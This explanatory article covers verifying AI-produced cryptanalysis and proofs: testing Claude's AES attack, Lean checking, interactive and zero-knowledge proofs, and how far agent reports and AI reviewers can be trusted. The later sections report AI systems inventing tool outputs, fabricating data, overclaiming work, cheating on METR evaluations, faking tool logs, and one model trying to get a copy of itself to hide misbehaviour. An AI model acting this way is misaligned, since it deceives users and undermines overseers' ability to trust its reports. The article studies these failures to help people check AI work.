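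This defect was one reason for adopting the final form of the fingerprint, which shows no such drop in its first seven bytes. The last six bytes are untested. If they had an equally large defect, Nasr and Carlini's figures imply that false matches would more than triple the running time, to about 2^91. The attacker could avoid this slowdown by storing more bytes of the fingerprint, so such a defect would not make the attack fail.

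Another experiment used real AES. For one key, Nasr and Carlini tried all 2^32 values of four bytes of the last round's key and compared each fingerprint with the correct table entry. Only the right guess matched. A 40-bit fingerprint, which would be useless for the attack, would also pass this test 255 times out of 256, so the near misses are more informative. If wrong guesses give random fingerprints, about 55,004 of them should agree with the correct entry in exactly three of the 12 bytes, and 54,666 did. The counts for other numbers of matching bytes fit equally well, as did the counts for the final fingerprint on a second key. These tests cover two keys and one table entry for each, with the other guessed bytes set correctly.

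### Running the whole attack in miniature

Testing the parts separately can't show that they work together, so Nasr and Carlini ran the complete attack on a toy version of AES. The toy has seven rounds, but it works on four 6-bit units instead of 16 bytes, and its key has only 24 bits. The attack takes far more work than trying all 2^24 keys (about 17 million), because it first builds a table of 71 billion entries. But it recovered all eight keys in one experiment and all 50 in another, which supports a success rate of at least 94% on the toy.

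The new attack made 1/64 as many lookups as the old one, as the theory predicts for 6-bit units. It was only about 18 times faster, taking 38 seconds per key instead of 680, because each of its fingerprints takes longer to compute. The experiment used a simpler version of the 2013 attack, with ten table parameters instead of the eleven needed for the full claim.

The last test returned to full-size AES with seven rounds, but used two shortcuts that a real attacker could not take. The program calculated the one correct table entry and hid it among 2^24 decoys, rather than building the whole table. It also used the secret key to choose a suitable message, rather than searching 2^105 encryptions for a suitable pair. From there it worked as a real attacker would, testing the right guess along with more than 16,000 wrong ones, and it recovered the whole 128-bit key in all 50 trials.

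This is good evidence that an attacker who has a suitable pair and the right table entry will find the key. No experiment confirms that 2^105 messages will contain a suitable pair. Claude kept that estimate from the 2013 attack. If it is wrong, both attacks need more data, but the new one is still faster than the old. A claimed improvement to a known attack is therefore easier to check than a completely new attack.

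### A week to find, a month to check

Claude found the bridge after three days of work on seven rounds and refined the attack over the next few days, producing about a billion tokens of text. According to Anthropic, two researchers who were not cryptographers then needed several hundred hours over nearly a month to become confident that the result was correct. They spent some of that time learning the field and writing the paper.

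The agents had looser standards. Anthropic's *Mythos Preview's Chain of Thought in Discovering the AES Möbius Bridge* (2026) describes a shared board on which agents counted a finding as validated once it had passed checks on three random keys. Three successes in three trials show only that the success rate is at least 37%, at 95% confidence. The document also reports that the agents' instructions gave the complexity of one older type of attack on seven rounds as 2^69, but one agent worked out that it was about 2^120.

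Nasr and Carlini designed the later tests themselves but asked a language model to run them. They published the code, so others can repeat the experiments.

Six cryptographers also commented on an early draft, among them Dunkelman, Keller and Shamir, and Derbez and Jean from the 2013 team. They were probably the best people to ask, but Nasr and Carlini don't say in their acknowledgements how much each of them checked. Live Science noted in *AI found a weakness in one of the world's most studied encryption* that the paper was self-published and had not been peer reviewed.

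Public criticism has mostly been about the attack's importance. Callas (2026), in *Anthropic A.I. Model Finds Flaws in Tough-to-Crack Encryption Algorithms*, called it "not really a big deal" because it applies to a reduced-round cipher and needs an impossible amount of data, but neither reason suggests that the mathematics is wrong.

The day after Anthropic's announcement, a cryptography archive received *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES* (Bao, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which may be closely related to Claude's attack. A cross-ratio is a combination of four numbers that no Möbius transformation can change, so the paper may use the same feature of the S-box. It is not necessarily a check of Claude's attack.

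No correction to the attack seems to have appeared since July. This is only mildly reassuring, because few people have a reason to spend a month checking an attack that threatens nobody.

### When the attack can be run

Claude's attack on 13 rounds of LEA needed far less checking because it runs on a desktop computer. The best earlier attack required 2^98 pairs of messages and 2^86 operations, so anyone assessing it had to examine the argument. People can time Claude's attack directly, without having to agree on how many lookups count as one encryption. Anthropic says it is much more confident in this attack than in the one on AES. It also reports a practical attack on six of the 32 rounds of Serpent, another cipher, where published attacks needed more than 2^70 pairs of messages.

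Outsiders can't benefit from this without the program, and in July Anthropic had not released the full LEA results. Anthropic also plans to extend the attack to 14 rounds. If that version is too slow to run, checking it could again depend on estimates.

Liu and colleagues report that models working only on paper on attacks that need very large computing resources "routinely miscount degrees of freedom", overlook special cases and leave out some of the resources required. They want the agent to first attack a version of the cipher small enough to break with the available computers, then add rounds or enlarge the cipher one step at a time. At each step, the last successful run provides measured values to compare with the theory.

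They say this makes the theory for larger versions trustworthy. It does make the theory more trustworthy, but a problem can begin just beyond the largest size anyone has tested. The fingerprint whose seventh byte failed, for example, had looked adequate for six bytes.

### Mistakes in human cryptanalysis

Human cryptanalysts also make mistakes in attacks they can't run, and peer review doesn't catch them all. In *Scrutinizing and Improving Impossible Differential Attacks*, Boura, Naya-Plasencia and Suder (2014) listed a series of flaws in published attacks of this type on the ciphers CLEFIA, Camellia, LBlock and Simon. Some of the attacks needed more distinct messages than the cipher can encrypt.

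Peyrin and Tan (2022), in *Mind Your Path*, checked differential characteristics from eight articles about the ciphers SKINNY and GIFT. A differential characteristic is a prediction of how a difference between two messages will change from round to round. Researchers usually calculate its probability by multiplying the probabilities for the separate rounds, as if the rounds were independent. Most of the characteristics Peyrin and Tan checked were impossible or worked for only a small share of keys.

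Neither study gives an error rate for cryptanalysis in general, since each covered one technique and a few ciphers. They do show that several published mistakes of the same kind can go unnoticed for years.

The AES attack's estimate of how often suitable pairs occur relies on a similar assumption of independence, and Nasr and Carlini say that nobody can verify such probabilities at this scale. The assumption is probably less risky here than for SKINNY and GIFT, because the AES attack mostly specifies which bytes differ, not by how much.

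Experts can also find errors quickly in an attack that nobody can run, when many of them have a strong reason to read the paper. In April 2024 Yilei Chen published a quantum algorithm that would have undermined lattice cryptography. Nobody could have run it, but within eight days two researchers had independently found a mistake that he couldn't repair.

### Checking a cost claim without the mathematics

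A person who has received a cost claim from an agent can find some kinds of error with arithmetic and small experiments:

1. Ask for the total as a number of repetitions multiplied by the cost of each, and recalculate it.
2. Compare the amount of data with the number of different messages the cipher can encrypt, which is 2^128 for AES.
3. Ask for the probability of success. The AES attack has a 63% chance with 2^105 messages, and reaching 95% takes about three times as much data and work.
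4. Check that every quantity has the same value wherever it appears in the write-up.
5. Have the agent program the basic step, and time it on a separate machine.
6. Run the whole attack on at least two small versions, and see whether the cost grows as the formula predicts.

Saarinen's experiments with two sizes of HAWK showed that a claim about how the work required for an attack grows with size was false. Nasr and Carlini used only one toy version of AES, so their experiment gives little evidence about that growth for their attack.

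Their paper gives the table in the 2013 attack 2^88 entries when describing the attack, but uses 2^80 when converting timings into totals. The discrepancy is harmless, because using the larger number would add about 3% to the running time of the 2013 attack as published and make Claude's improvement look very slightly better.

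## Can a proof checked by computer replace a human reader?

A computer can check that each step of a proof follows from the ones before. But someone still has to read the statement being proved, because an attack on a cipher is easy to describe wrongly.

This division of labour can save a lot of reading. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published 249 pages of mathematics on ten long-standing problems, with proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a reader who relies on Lean needs to examine only twelve statements. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credits the arguments to the AI system, while the company takes responsibility for their correctness.

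### How Lean checks a proof

A theorem in Lean has a name, a list of assumptions, a claim and a proof. The assumptions and the claim together make up the statement.

To check that 2 + 2 = 4, Lean uses two rules that define addition. The first is that n + 0 is n. The second is that n plus the number after m is the number after n + m. The first rule gives 2 + 0 = 2. The second then gives 2 + 1 = 3, the number after 2, and 2 + 2 = 4, the number after 3.

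Longer proofs are built from similar logical steps, such as concluding B from "A" and "A implies B". Authors use programs called tactics to search for these steps rather than writing them all out, and a small part of Lean called the kernel checks the result. Even if a tactic has a bug or the author is an unreliable agent, the kernel should reject any step that breaks its rules. Programmers have also written independent kernels, so a reader can check the same proof with a second one.

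Lean accepts some statements, called axioms, without proof. Most mathematics in Lean uses the same three, one of which permits choosing an element from any non-empty collection. The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists the axioms that the theorem depends on. If the author has left a gap with Lean's placeholder, `sorry`, the list includes `sorryAx`. Any other axiom beyond the usual three needs an explanation, because an agent could declare the desired theorem to be an axiom and prove it in one line.

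### A true theorem that misses the point

OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems*, which describes an early AI system for Lean, contains an example of a statement that went wrong. In a school algebra problem, f(x) = ax + b and g(x) = bx + a, where a and b are different, and f(g(x)) − g(f(x)) = b − a. The task is to prove that a + b = 0. By hand, the left side works out to a² − b² + b − a, so a² = b². Since a and b differ, a = −b.

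The second assumption in the Lean version is `f x = b * x + a`, with f where g should be. When x = 0, the first assumption makes f(0) equal to b and the second makes it equal to a. But the statement also requires a and b to be different, so no numbers satisfy all the assumptions.

Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean would also have accepted a proof that a + b = 1000. The system's proof sets x to 0, where the contradiction appears. OpenAI presented this proof as an example of chaining several non-trivial steps.

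Mathematicians call such a theorem vacuous. The Tau Ceti Project, which uses AI to review Lean proofs, instructs its reviewers to look for vacuous statements. A reader can check for them by asking for one concrete case that meets every assumption. The Lean version has no such case, but the original problem does. If a = 1 and b = −1, then f(g(x)) = −x and g(f(x)) = −x + 2, so f(g(x)) − g(f(x)) = −2, as required.

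### What a theorem about an attack has to include

Suppose an agent offers a Lean proof that it can break RSA. The table lists four statements the agent might have proved, each stronger than the one before.

| Statement | What would make it true |
|---|---|
| For every public key, there is a program that prints the private key | For the textbook modulus 3233, the program "print 2753" |
| One program prints the private key for every public key | A program that tries every possible factor |
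| One program does this in under 10^15 steps for every 617-digit modulus | A program with an impossibly large table of all the private keys |
| One program does this in under 10^15 steps and fits on an ordinary disk | A practical attack |

Only the last would worry a bank, and even then the theorem should be about a particular program that the reader has, not just about whether such a program exists.

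An ordinary function in Lean has no running time attached, so a proof can easily leave out how long an attack takes. The author has to define what counts as a step, and how to measure memory and data if the attack needs much of either. A theorem that the program returns the right key may be correct without showing whether the program will finish in a practical amount of time.

Assumptions about randomness, like the one in the AES work's Lean theorem, are just as important. Lean checks what follows from an assumption, but not whether the assumption is true of a real cipher.

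A reader who can't follow the proof can still ask the agent to translate the formal statement into plain language, symbol by symbol, including the definitions it uses. The reader should then look for a named program, limits on its resources, a success rate, and any assumption the announcement didn't mention. Someone who knows Lean can check this translation much faster than the whole proof.

### Where the text and the code differ

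On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory exists, meaning that part of the framework behind particle physics is mathematically consistent. The company described this as part of a Millennium Prize problem, which carries a $1 million reward. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critical blog post, objects that the official problem explicitly excludes the weak kind of existence in the Lean theorem unless the solver also proves further properties. The physicists to whom OpenAI entrusted the proof have since published assessments, which mainly check that the Lean statement matches the plain-language claim, according to a later post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*. If the critic is right, the Lean statement could pass that check and the press release would still be misleading.

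On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the seven, as both a paper and a Lean proof. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Hansen (2026) found that the Lean proof does not match the paper's argument. The team needed two weeks of detailed checking to notice this, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*. Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports.

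The Lean proof is enough to show that the theorem is true, if its statement of the theorem is right. But no computer has checked the argument in the paper, which people read to learn why the theorem is true. Mathematicians have learned little from the paper so far. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the proof.

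Hansen also argues that no algorithm can faithfully translate every mathematical text into a formal language, because resolving the ambiguities is harder than any computational problem. This result is about all possible texts, so it doesn't stop a person from comparing one short statement with one short claim.

### KINDI's false lemma

Human readers can also miss an error in a proof. KINDI, an encryption scheme submitted to NIST, lets a sender use a recipient's public key to send them a new secret key. An attacker may alter an encrypted message slightly and check whether the recipient still obtains the same key, because the result can depend on the recipient's private key.

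The usual defence is for the recipient to encrypt the decrypted result again and reject the message unless the two encrypted versions match exactly. KINDI omits this step to save time. The submission justifies this with a lemma (a smaller theorem used in a longer proof) that only one encrypted message can decrypt to any particular key.

Fluri and colleagues explain that the lemma is false because small changes to an encrypted message can leave the resulting key the same. Claude Mythos 5 used the recipient's reactions to altered messages to recover the private key. Fluri and colleagues know of no earlier report of the flaw.

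An attempt to prove the lemma in Lean should have failed if the formal definitions described KINDI accurately. But a reader can refute the lemma without Lean, by using KINDI's own software to confirm that two different encrypted messages decrypt to the same key.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing the repository, reports that about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs.

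OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company revised fourteen others, correcting proofs and claims and clarifying assumptions. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the errors, while OpenAI credits an internal audit, as Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports.

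According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, none of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof. This is weak evidence that Lean keeps errors out, because all three failed for the same reason and so amount to roughly one case. About 58% of the main results have no Lean proof, so a single faulty result would probably be one of them even if Lean made no difference. The way Lean's kernel works is a stronger reason to trust the other 42%.

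Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one verified in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The number of withdrawals may therefore be small partly because experts have read little of the collection closely.

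### A counterexample that anyone can calculate

The recent counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture doesn't need a reader or a Lean proof, because calculation can settle it.

The conjecture is about rules that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. For example, one rule turns (x, y) into (x + y², y). The derivatives of its two parts form a table with 1 and 2y in the first row and 0 and 1 in the second. The determinant of this table is 1 × 1 − 2y × 0 = 1. The conjecture held that whenever a rule's determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial rule reverses it. In this example, the rule that turns (u, v) into (u − v², v) reverses the first.

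A counterexample to the conjecture consists of a rule with a constant non-zero determinant and two different points that it sends to the same place, which shows that the rule can't be reversed. The reader can have a computer algebra program multiply out the determinant, then substitute both points. Both parts of the check are necessary. For example, the rule (x, y) → (x², y) sends (1, 0) and (−1, 0) to the same point, but it isn't a counterexample because its determinant, 2x, isn't constant.

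### Checking a long calculation

Lean checks arguments. There are also ways to check that a computer has done a long calculation correctly without repeating all of it.

In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick test for matrix multiplication. A matrix is a table of numbers, and each entry in the product of A and B combines a row of A with a column of B. Suppose an agent claims that C is the product of these two:

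```
A = 1 2     B = 5 6     C = 19 22
    3 4         7 8         43 51
```

The checker picks a random 0 or 1 for each column, for example (1, 1). Multiplying B by this pair means adding up each of its rows, which gives (11, 15). Multiplying A by that result gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. Adding up the rows of C gives 41 and 94, so C is wrong. (The last entry should be 50.)

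The pair (0, 1) also exposes the error, while (0, 0) and (1, 0) miss it. For matrices of any size, a random choice of 0s and 1s misses an error at most half the time, because changing the 0 or 1 for a column that contains an error changes the difference between the two results. The chance that twenty independent tests all miss it is less than one in a million. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the school method takes 10^12 multiplications, and the twenty tests together take about 6 × 10^9.

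In 1989 Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan extended this idea to programs in general. Their checkers test a program's answer by running the program on related questions. Suppose the program reports that two networks of dots and lines are different, meaning that no relabelling of the dots turns one into the other. The checker secretly picks one of the two at random, randomly relabels its dots, and runs the program to see whether it reports that the result matches the first network. If the original networks are the same, the relabelled network doesn't reveal which one the checker picked, so the program's answer will disagree with the pick half the time. The checker can therefore test an answer of "different" even when nobody knows a short certificate for it.

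A certifying algorithm makes the work easier by supplying a certificate with each answer. In the earlier RSA example, the equation 1 = 2 × 3120 − 367 × 17 certified that 3120 and 17 have no common factor above 1. Any number that divides both 3120 and 17 must divide the right-hand side, so it must divide 1.

### Questioning a more powerful computer

In 2008, Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum published a method that lets someone with a slow computer check certain long calculations done on a fast one. It relies on the older sum-check protocol, in which a checker questions a prover about a large sum.

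Suppose g(x, y) = 2x + y + 3xy, and the prover claims that its values for x and y equal to 0 or 1 add up to 9. There are only four values here (0, 1, 2 and 6), but with thirty variables there would be about a billion. The protocol runs as follows:

1. The prover adds up the values for y = 0 and y = 1, leaving x open, and sends the result, 7x + 1.
2. The checker substitutes x = 0 and x = 1, gets 1 and 8, and confirms that they add up to 9.
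3. The checker picks a random x, say 5. The formula 7x + 1 gives 36, so g(5, 0) and g(5, 1) should add up to 36.
4. The prover sends g(5, y) = 16y + 10. The checker substitutes 0 and 1 and gets 10 + 26 = 36.
5. The checker picks a random y, say 3. The prover's formula gives 58, and the checker calculates g(5, 3) directly and also gets 58.

A prover who claimed a total of 10 would have to send a false formula in the first step, such as 8x + 1. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false formula almost certainly gives a wrong value at a random x chosen from a large range. The prover must then defend another false sum, and the last step shows that the claim is false.

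Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum treat a calculation as a series of layers and use the protocol to work back from the output to the input. The checker's work depends mainly on the number of layers and the size of the input, so the method is most useful for calculations with many steps that can run in parallel.

In 2024 Noga Amit, Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Rothblum applied interactive proofs to AI. They trained a small model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove its answer with an equation like the one above. The checker is an ordinary program that rejects every wrong answer, whichever model produced it, so the worst a badly trained model can do is fail to prove a right one. Lewis Hammond and Sam Adam-Day later experimented with using trained models as checkers, including for judging computer code. These checkers can handle questions for which nobody has written an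 exact test, but they aren't guaranteed to reject wrong answers.

All these methods check a calculation that somebody has carried out. In the sum-check protocol, the prover has to add up the billion values, even though the checker doesn't. A prover for the seven-round AES attack would have to do work equivalent to about 2^89 encryptions before it could answer the checker's questions. The methods could confirm the parts of the attack that did run, but those are quick enough to repeat anyway. For the rest, one can only prove what the attack would do, and that requires a formal statement that includes all the attack's resource requirements and assumptions.

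### Proving something without revealing it

Someone who has an attack may want to prove that it works without revealing it to criminals. Zero-knowledge proofs, which Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985, make this possible for some claims.

In the earlier Diffie–Hellman example, the prime was 23, the base was 5, the private key was 6 and the public key was 8. To prove that they know the private key, the prover picks a random number, say 10, and sends the remainder when 5^10 is divided by 23, which is 9. The checker then tosses a coin. On heads, the prover reveals the random number, and the checker confirms that 5^10 leaves 9. On tails, the prover reveals only the sum of the random number and the private key, 16, and the checker confirms that 5^16 and 9 × 8 leave the same remainder, 3.

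Someone without the key can prepare for heads or for tails but not both, since subtracting one answer from the other would reveal the key. They therefore fail half the time, and twenty rounds leave them less than one chance in a million. The checker learns nothing about the key, because the random number hides it in the sum and each round uses a new one. (The sum wraps round at 22, so that its size gives nothing away.)

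In March 2026 Google's quantum researchers published a zero-knowledge proof about their improved quantum circuits for breaking the 256-bit elliptic-curve keys that protect Bitcoin, but kept the circuits secret. They estimated that a quantum computer with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break these keys in minutes. Earlier estimates called for about twenty times as many qubits.

The proof is about a public program that takes a hidden circuit, counts its qubits and operations, and tests whether it adds points on Bitcoin's curve correctly. It shows that Google has a circuit within the stated limits that passed about 9,000 tests. The program derives the test inputs from a fingerprint of the circuit, so Google couldn't simply pick inputs that worked. An ordinary computer can run these tests because adding points doesn't require quantum effects. But the proof doesn't cover the step from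 this circuit to a complete attack using 500,000 physical qubits, which depends on assumptions about how well future hardware will correct errors.

It also depends on the public program being right. In April the security company Trail of Bits produced a proof that passed Google's check, even though it described an impossible circuit with none of the most resource-intensive operations. The company exploited bugs in the program that did the counting and testing, which Google then fixed. Until the fix, passing the check was not good evidence that Google's figures were right, though the forgery didn't show that they were wrong.

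## Can the agent's own report, or a second AI's review, be believed?

An agent can run most of the checks described so far on its own work, and it will often report that it has. Such a report can mislead in three ways. The agent may never have run the check, the check may have tested the wrong thing, or the check may have run where the agent could affect the outcome.

### Calculations that never happened

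In April 2025 the research group Transluce published conversations with a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model. In one, a user asked for a random prime number. The model gave a number, claimed to have confirmed that it was prime with SymPy, a mathematics package for Python, and showed the program's supposed output. But this version of o3 could not run programs, and the number was divisible by 3, which anyone could have found by adding up its digits. The model then blamed a copying error and claimed that the real prime was lost because it had closed the program.

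Today's agents can run programs, but they still sometimes invent results. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026), a paper on using agents in the Earth sciences, reports that after a failed download, agents generated random numbers and stored them in variables named like a scientific model's output. An automatic check now stops any run that does this, and it has already done so.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured how often current agents claim to have done work they haven't. The researchers gave twelve models five tasks that each required reading a set of files, such as vetting a collection of mathematical proofs or auditing the security of a billing service. The prompt also asked each agent to describe what its review had covered, and the researchers compared that description with the record of what the agent had opened.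 They counted a file as opened if the agent had seen at least one line from it that appeared nowhere else.

Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In these incomplete runs, the agent claimed to have read everything 52.8% of the time, didn't mention the gap 27.5% of the time, and disclosed it only 19.6% of the time. The share of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

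OpenAI attributed o3's false claims to training that rewarded attempts for looking successful. It tried to correct this by giving models impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. Three GPT-5.6 models released after that change still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete runs.

Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files, so they could see what the false reports concealed.

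| What the agent did | Planted defects it missed |
|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a complete review | 58% |
| Left files unopened and didn't mention it | 42% |
| Left files unopened and disclosed it | 77% |

The agents that disclosed the gap missed the most defects, but their users knew that the review was incomplete. The rows aren't perfectly comparable, because the proof-review task had defects that were hard to find and also produced a larger share of honest reports. The researchers chose demanding tasks because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so 67.9% is not the rate for ordinary work.

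Checking the agent's log can catch an invented number, which won't be there, but a number that is in the log may still be reported for the wrong experiment. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) distinguishes these two errors. For example, if an agent reports the running time of a five-round attack as that of a six-round attack, the log will contain the number, but as a result of the five-round attack.

### Checks that test the wrong thing

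An agent can run a real test, pass it, and draw a conclusion that the test doesn't support. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) finds that 69.3% of false claims overstate success. In one case, an agent reported a job as done after its changes passed 225 tests, but the changes were not where the user needed them, and none of the tests could have detected that. Another agent predicted that a program would start normally, although it had tested the program without its actual services.

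In 56 of the false claims, the agent inferred a broader result from a completed step or a narrow test. A cryptanalytic agent would make the same mistake if it tested its attack only on keys from its own generator and reported that the attack works on the scheme.

Agents also mistake random variation for progress. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) compared agents' verdicts on their own experiments with the measured results. In one model-training task, repeating a run with the same settings shifted the result more than most of the agents' changes did. The agents claimed improvements several times more often than they made them, and 194 of 324 follow-up experiments built on a gain that wasn't real.

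The running time of many attacks depends on luck. If a program tries the possible keys in random order, a second run has about a one-in-four chance of taking no more than half as long as the first. An agent that changed one line between the two runs could easily report that it had doubled the attack's speed, even if the change had no effect.

### Checks that the agent can influence

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, ran into this problem in June while evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software.

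METR estimated the time horizon at about 11.3 hours if the cheating runs counted as failures, more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, and 71 hours if they were left out (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours). Someone who checked only whether each run had passed would have gotten the highest figure. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

An agent's log can be unreliable for the same reason. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of an incident in July, when agents in an OpenAI security test broke into the AI company Hugging Face. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool-use records.

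The remedy is to keep the check out of the agent's reach, as *CryptanalysisBench* does by holding the secrets on a separate machine.

### Altering the answer

A user who has received factors, a key or a collision can check the answer without relying on anything in the report:

1. Copy only the answer to a machine that the agent has never had access to. Leave the agent's checking program behind.
2. Get the modulus, public key or known plaintext again from its original source.
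3. Run the check with standard software.
4. Change one digit of the answer and run the check again. It should now fail.

The last step tests the check itself. Changing the second factor in the earlier factorisation, 1,022,117 = 1,009 × 1,013, to 1,014 makes the product 1,023,126, so the check should report a mismatch. If it still reports success, it isn't testing the answer. It may print the same message whatever the input, or it may be reading a saved copy of the correct factors.

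A check can pass this test and still be too weak. The earlier check modulo 9, for example, would reject 1,014 but accept 1,031, so swapping two digits is a useful second test. A short script can also change each digit in turn to expose a check that covers only part of the answer.

An altered DES key may occasionally still work, because programs usually store the key as 64 bits but the cipher uses only 56 of them. Changing one digit may affect only a bit that the cipher ignores. If the check accepts an altered key, the user should try changing other digits before concluding that the check is faulty.

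A user checking a Lean proof can add a false theorem, such as 2 + 2 = 5, with a proof copied from a true one. If Lean accepts it, something is wrong with the installation.

### How much does a second reviewer add?

If an attack needs too much computation to run, the user has no answer to alter, so they may ask a second AI to review the argument. This review helps less if the two AIs tend to miss the same errors.

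Suppose each reviewer misses a given error with probability m. If their misses are independent, both miss it with probability m². If the misses have correlation r, the probability is

m² + r·m(1 − m).

This follows from scoring a miss as 1 and a catch as 0. Each reviewer's score then has average m and variance m(1 − m). The product of the two scores is 1 only when both reviewers miss, so its average is the probability that both miss. By the definition of correlation, that probability is m² + r·m(1 − m).

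With m = 0.2 and r = 0.5, both reviewers miss the error 12% of the time, compared with 4% if they were independent. When the first reviewer misses it, the second also misses it with probability 0.12/0.2, or 60%.

Adding more reviewers helps less when their errors are correlated. If the average correlation between their errors is r, n reviewers provide about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. At r = 0.5, any number of reviewers is worth fewer than 2 independent ones.

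*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured these correlations by asking models to choose the better of two answers. On 400 pairs of answers, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have, close to the 7.4 times that the formula above predicts with m = 0.08. By the second formula, the three models were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. A majority vote among them was right 93.3% of the time, barely more often than a single model.

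Using another company's model may not help much either. In the same study, errors correlated at 0.42 among leading models from different companies and at 0.40 among three Google models. An earlier comparison of more than 350 models, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), found that models from the same developer had more errors in common, but also that errors were more correlated among the more accurate models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

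Small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, made quite different mistakes from the leading models (the correlation was only 0.07), but they made many more. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the number of effectively independent judges, but the larger group was slightly less accurate than GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone.

Some of this correlation may come from the answer key. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of AI judge were wrong in the same places, and it lists disagreement among the human raters as one possible reason. If the official answer is doubtful, two sound judges can appear to share an error. None of these studies was about cryptanalysis, so r = 0.5 is plausible for that field but has not been measured there.

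A second reviewer is still worth having. With m = 0.08 and r = 0.56, it would catch about 40% of the errors the first missed. Saarinen says he finds it extremely useful in his own cryptographic work to have models from different vendors check each other.

Combining lists of specific errors also works better than taking a vote. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71, and all of them together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. This is worrying for cryptanalysis, because an attack can fail if its analysis omits a special case or some of the required computation. Litvak didn't count false alarms, which also accumulate when lists are combined.

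The reviewer should also start in a new session, with the argument but no instructions from the agent that wrote it. METR reports that OpenAI disclosed incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

### Reviewing research-level proofs

The best evidence on how well AI reviews difficult mathematics comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute problems from their own research. For *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), four AI systems produced 39 solutions to ten problems, and two or three expert referees judged each solution.

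Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, used the referees' reports to test an AI reviewer. They excluded the system that made the most errors and any solutions on which the referees disagreed, which left 16 proofs containing 24 errors. GPT-5.5, instructed to check the definitions and look for counterexamples, found 54% of the errors. About a quarter of its objections didn't match anything the referees had found. Repeating the same review turned up almost nothing new, so a model that reviews a proof several times will mostly miss the same errors each time.

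We can use these numbers to estimate how much a clean review lowers the chance of an error. Suppose an argument has an even chance of containing one serious error, and a reviewer that misses 46% of errors finds nothing wrong. Even if this reviewer never objects to a sound argument, the chance of an error falls only from 50% to 32%. If a second reviewer with the same miss rate also finds nothing, the chance falls to 25% if the two reviewers' misses are correlated at r = 0.5, or to 17% if they are independent.

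Barkallah and colleagues found 66% of the errors by dividing each proof into blocks. The reviewing model rewrites the proof so that each block lists its assumptions, conclusions and reasoning, then checks the blocks one at a time. In one competition proof, an early step showed that a set couldn't contain both a number and its negative. A later step took this to mean that all the non-zero numbers in the set had the same sign. The set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. Placing the two statements side by side exposes a mismatch that is easy to miss when they are pages apart.

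AI reviewers catch a smaller share of errors as the mathematics gets harder. With eight runs, the smaller model GPT-5.4 mini caught about 90% of the errors in competition-level proofs. It caught about 60% in 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected a mistake.

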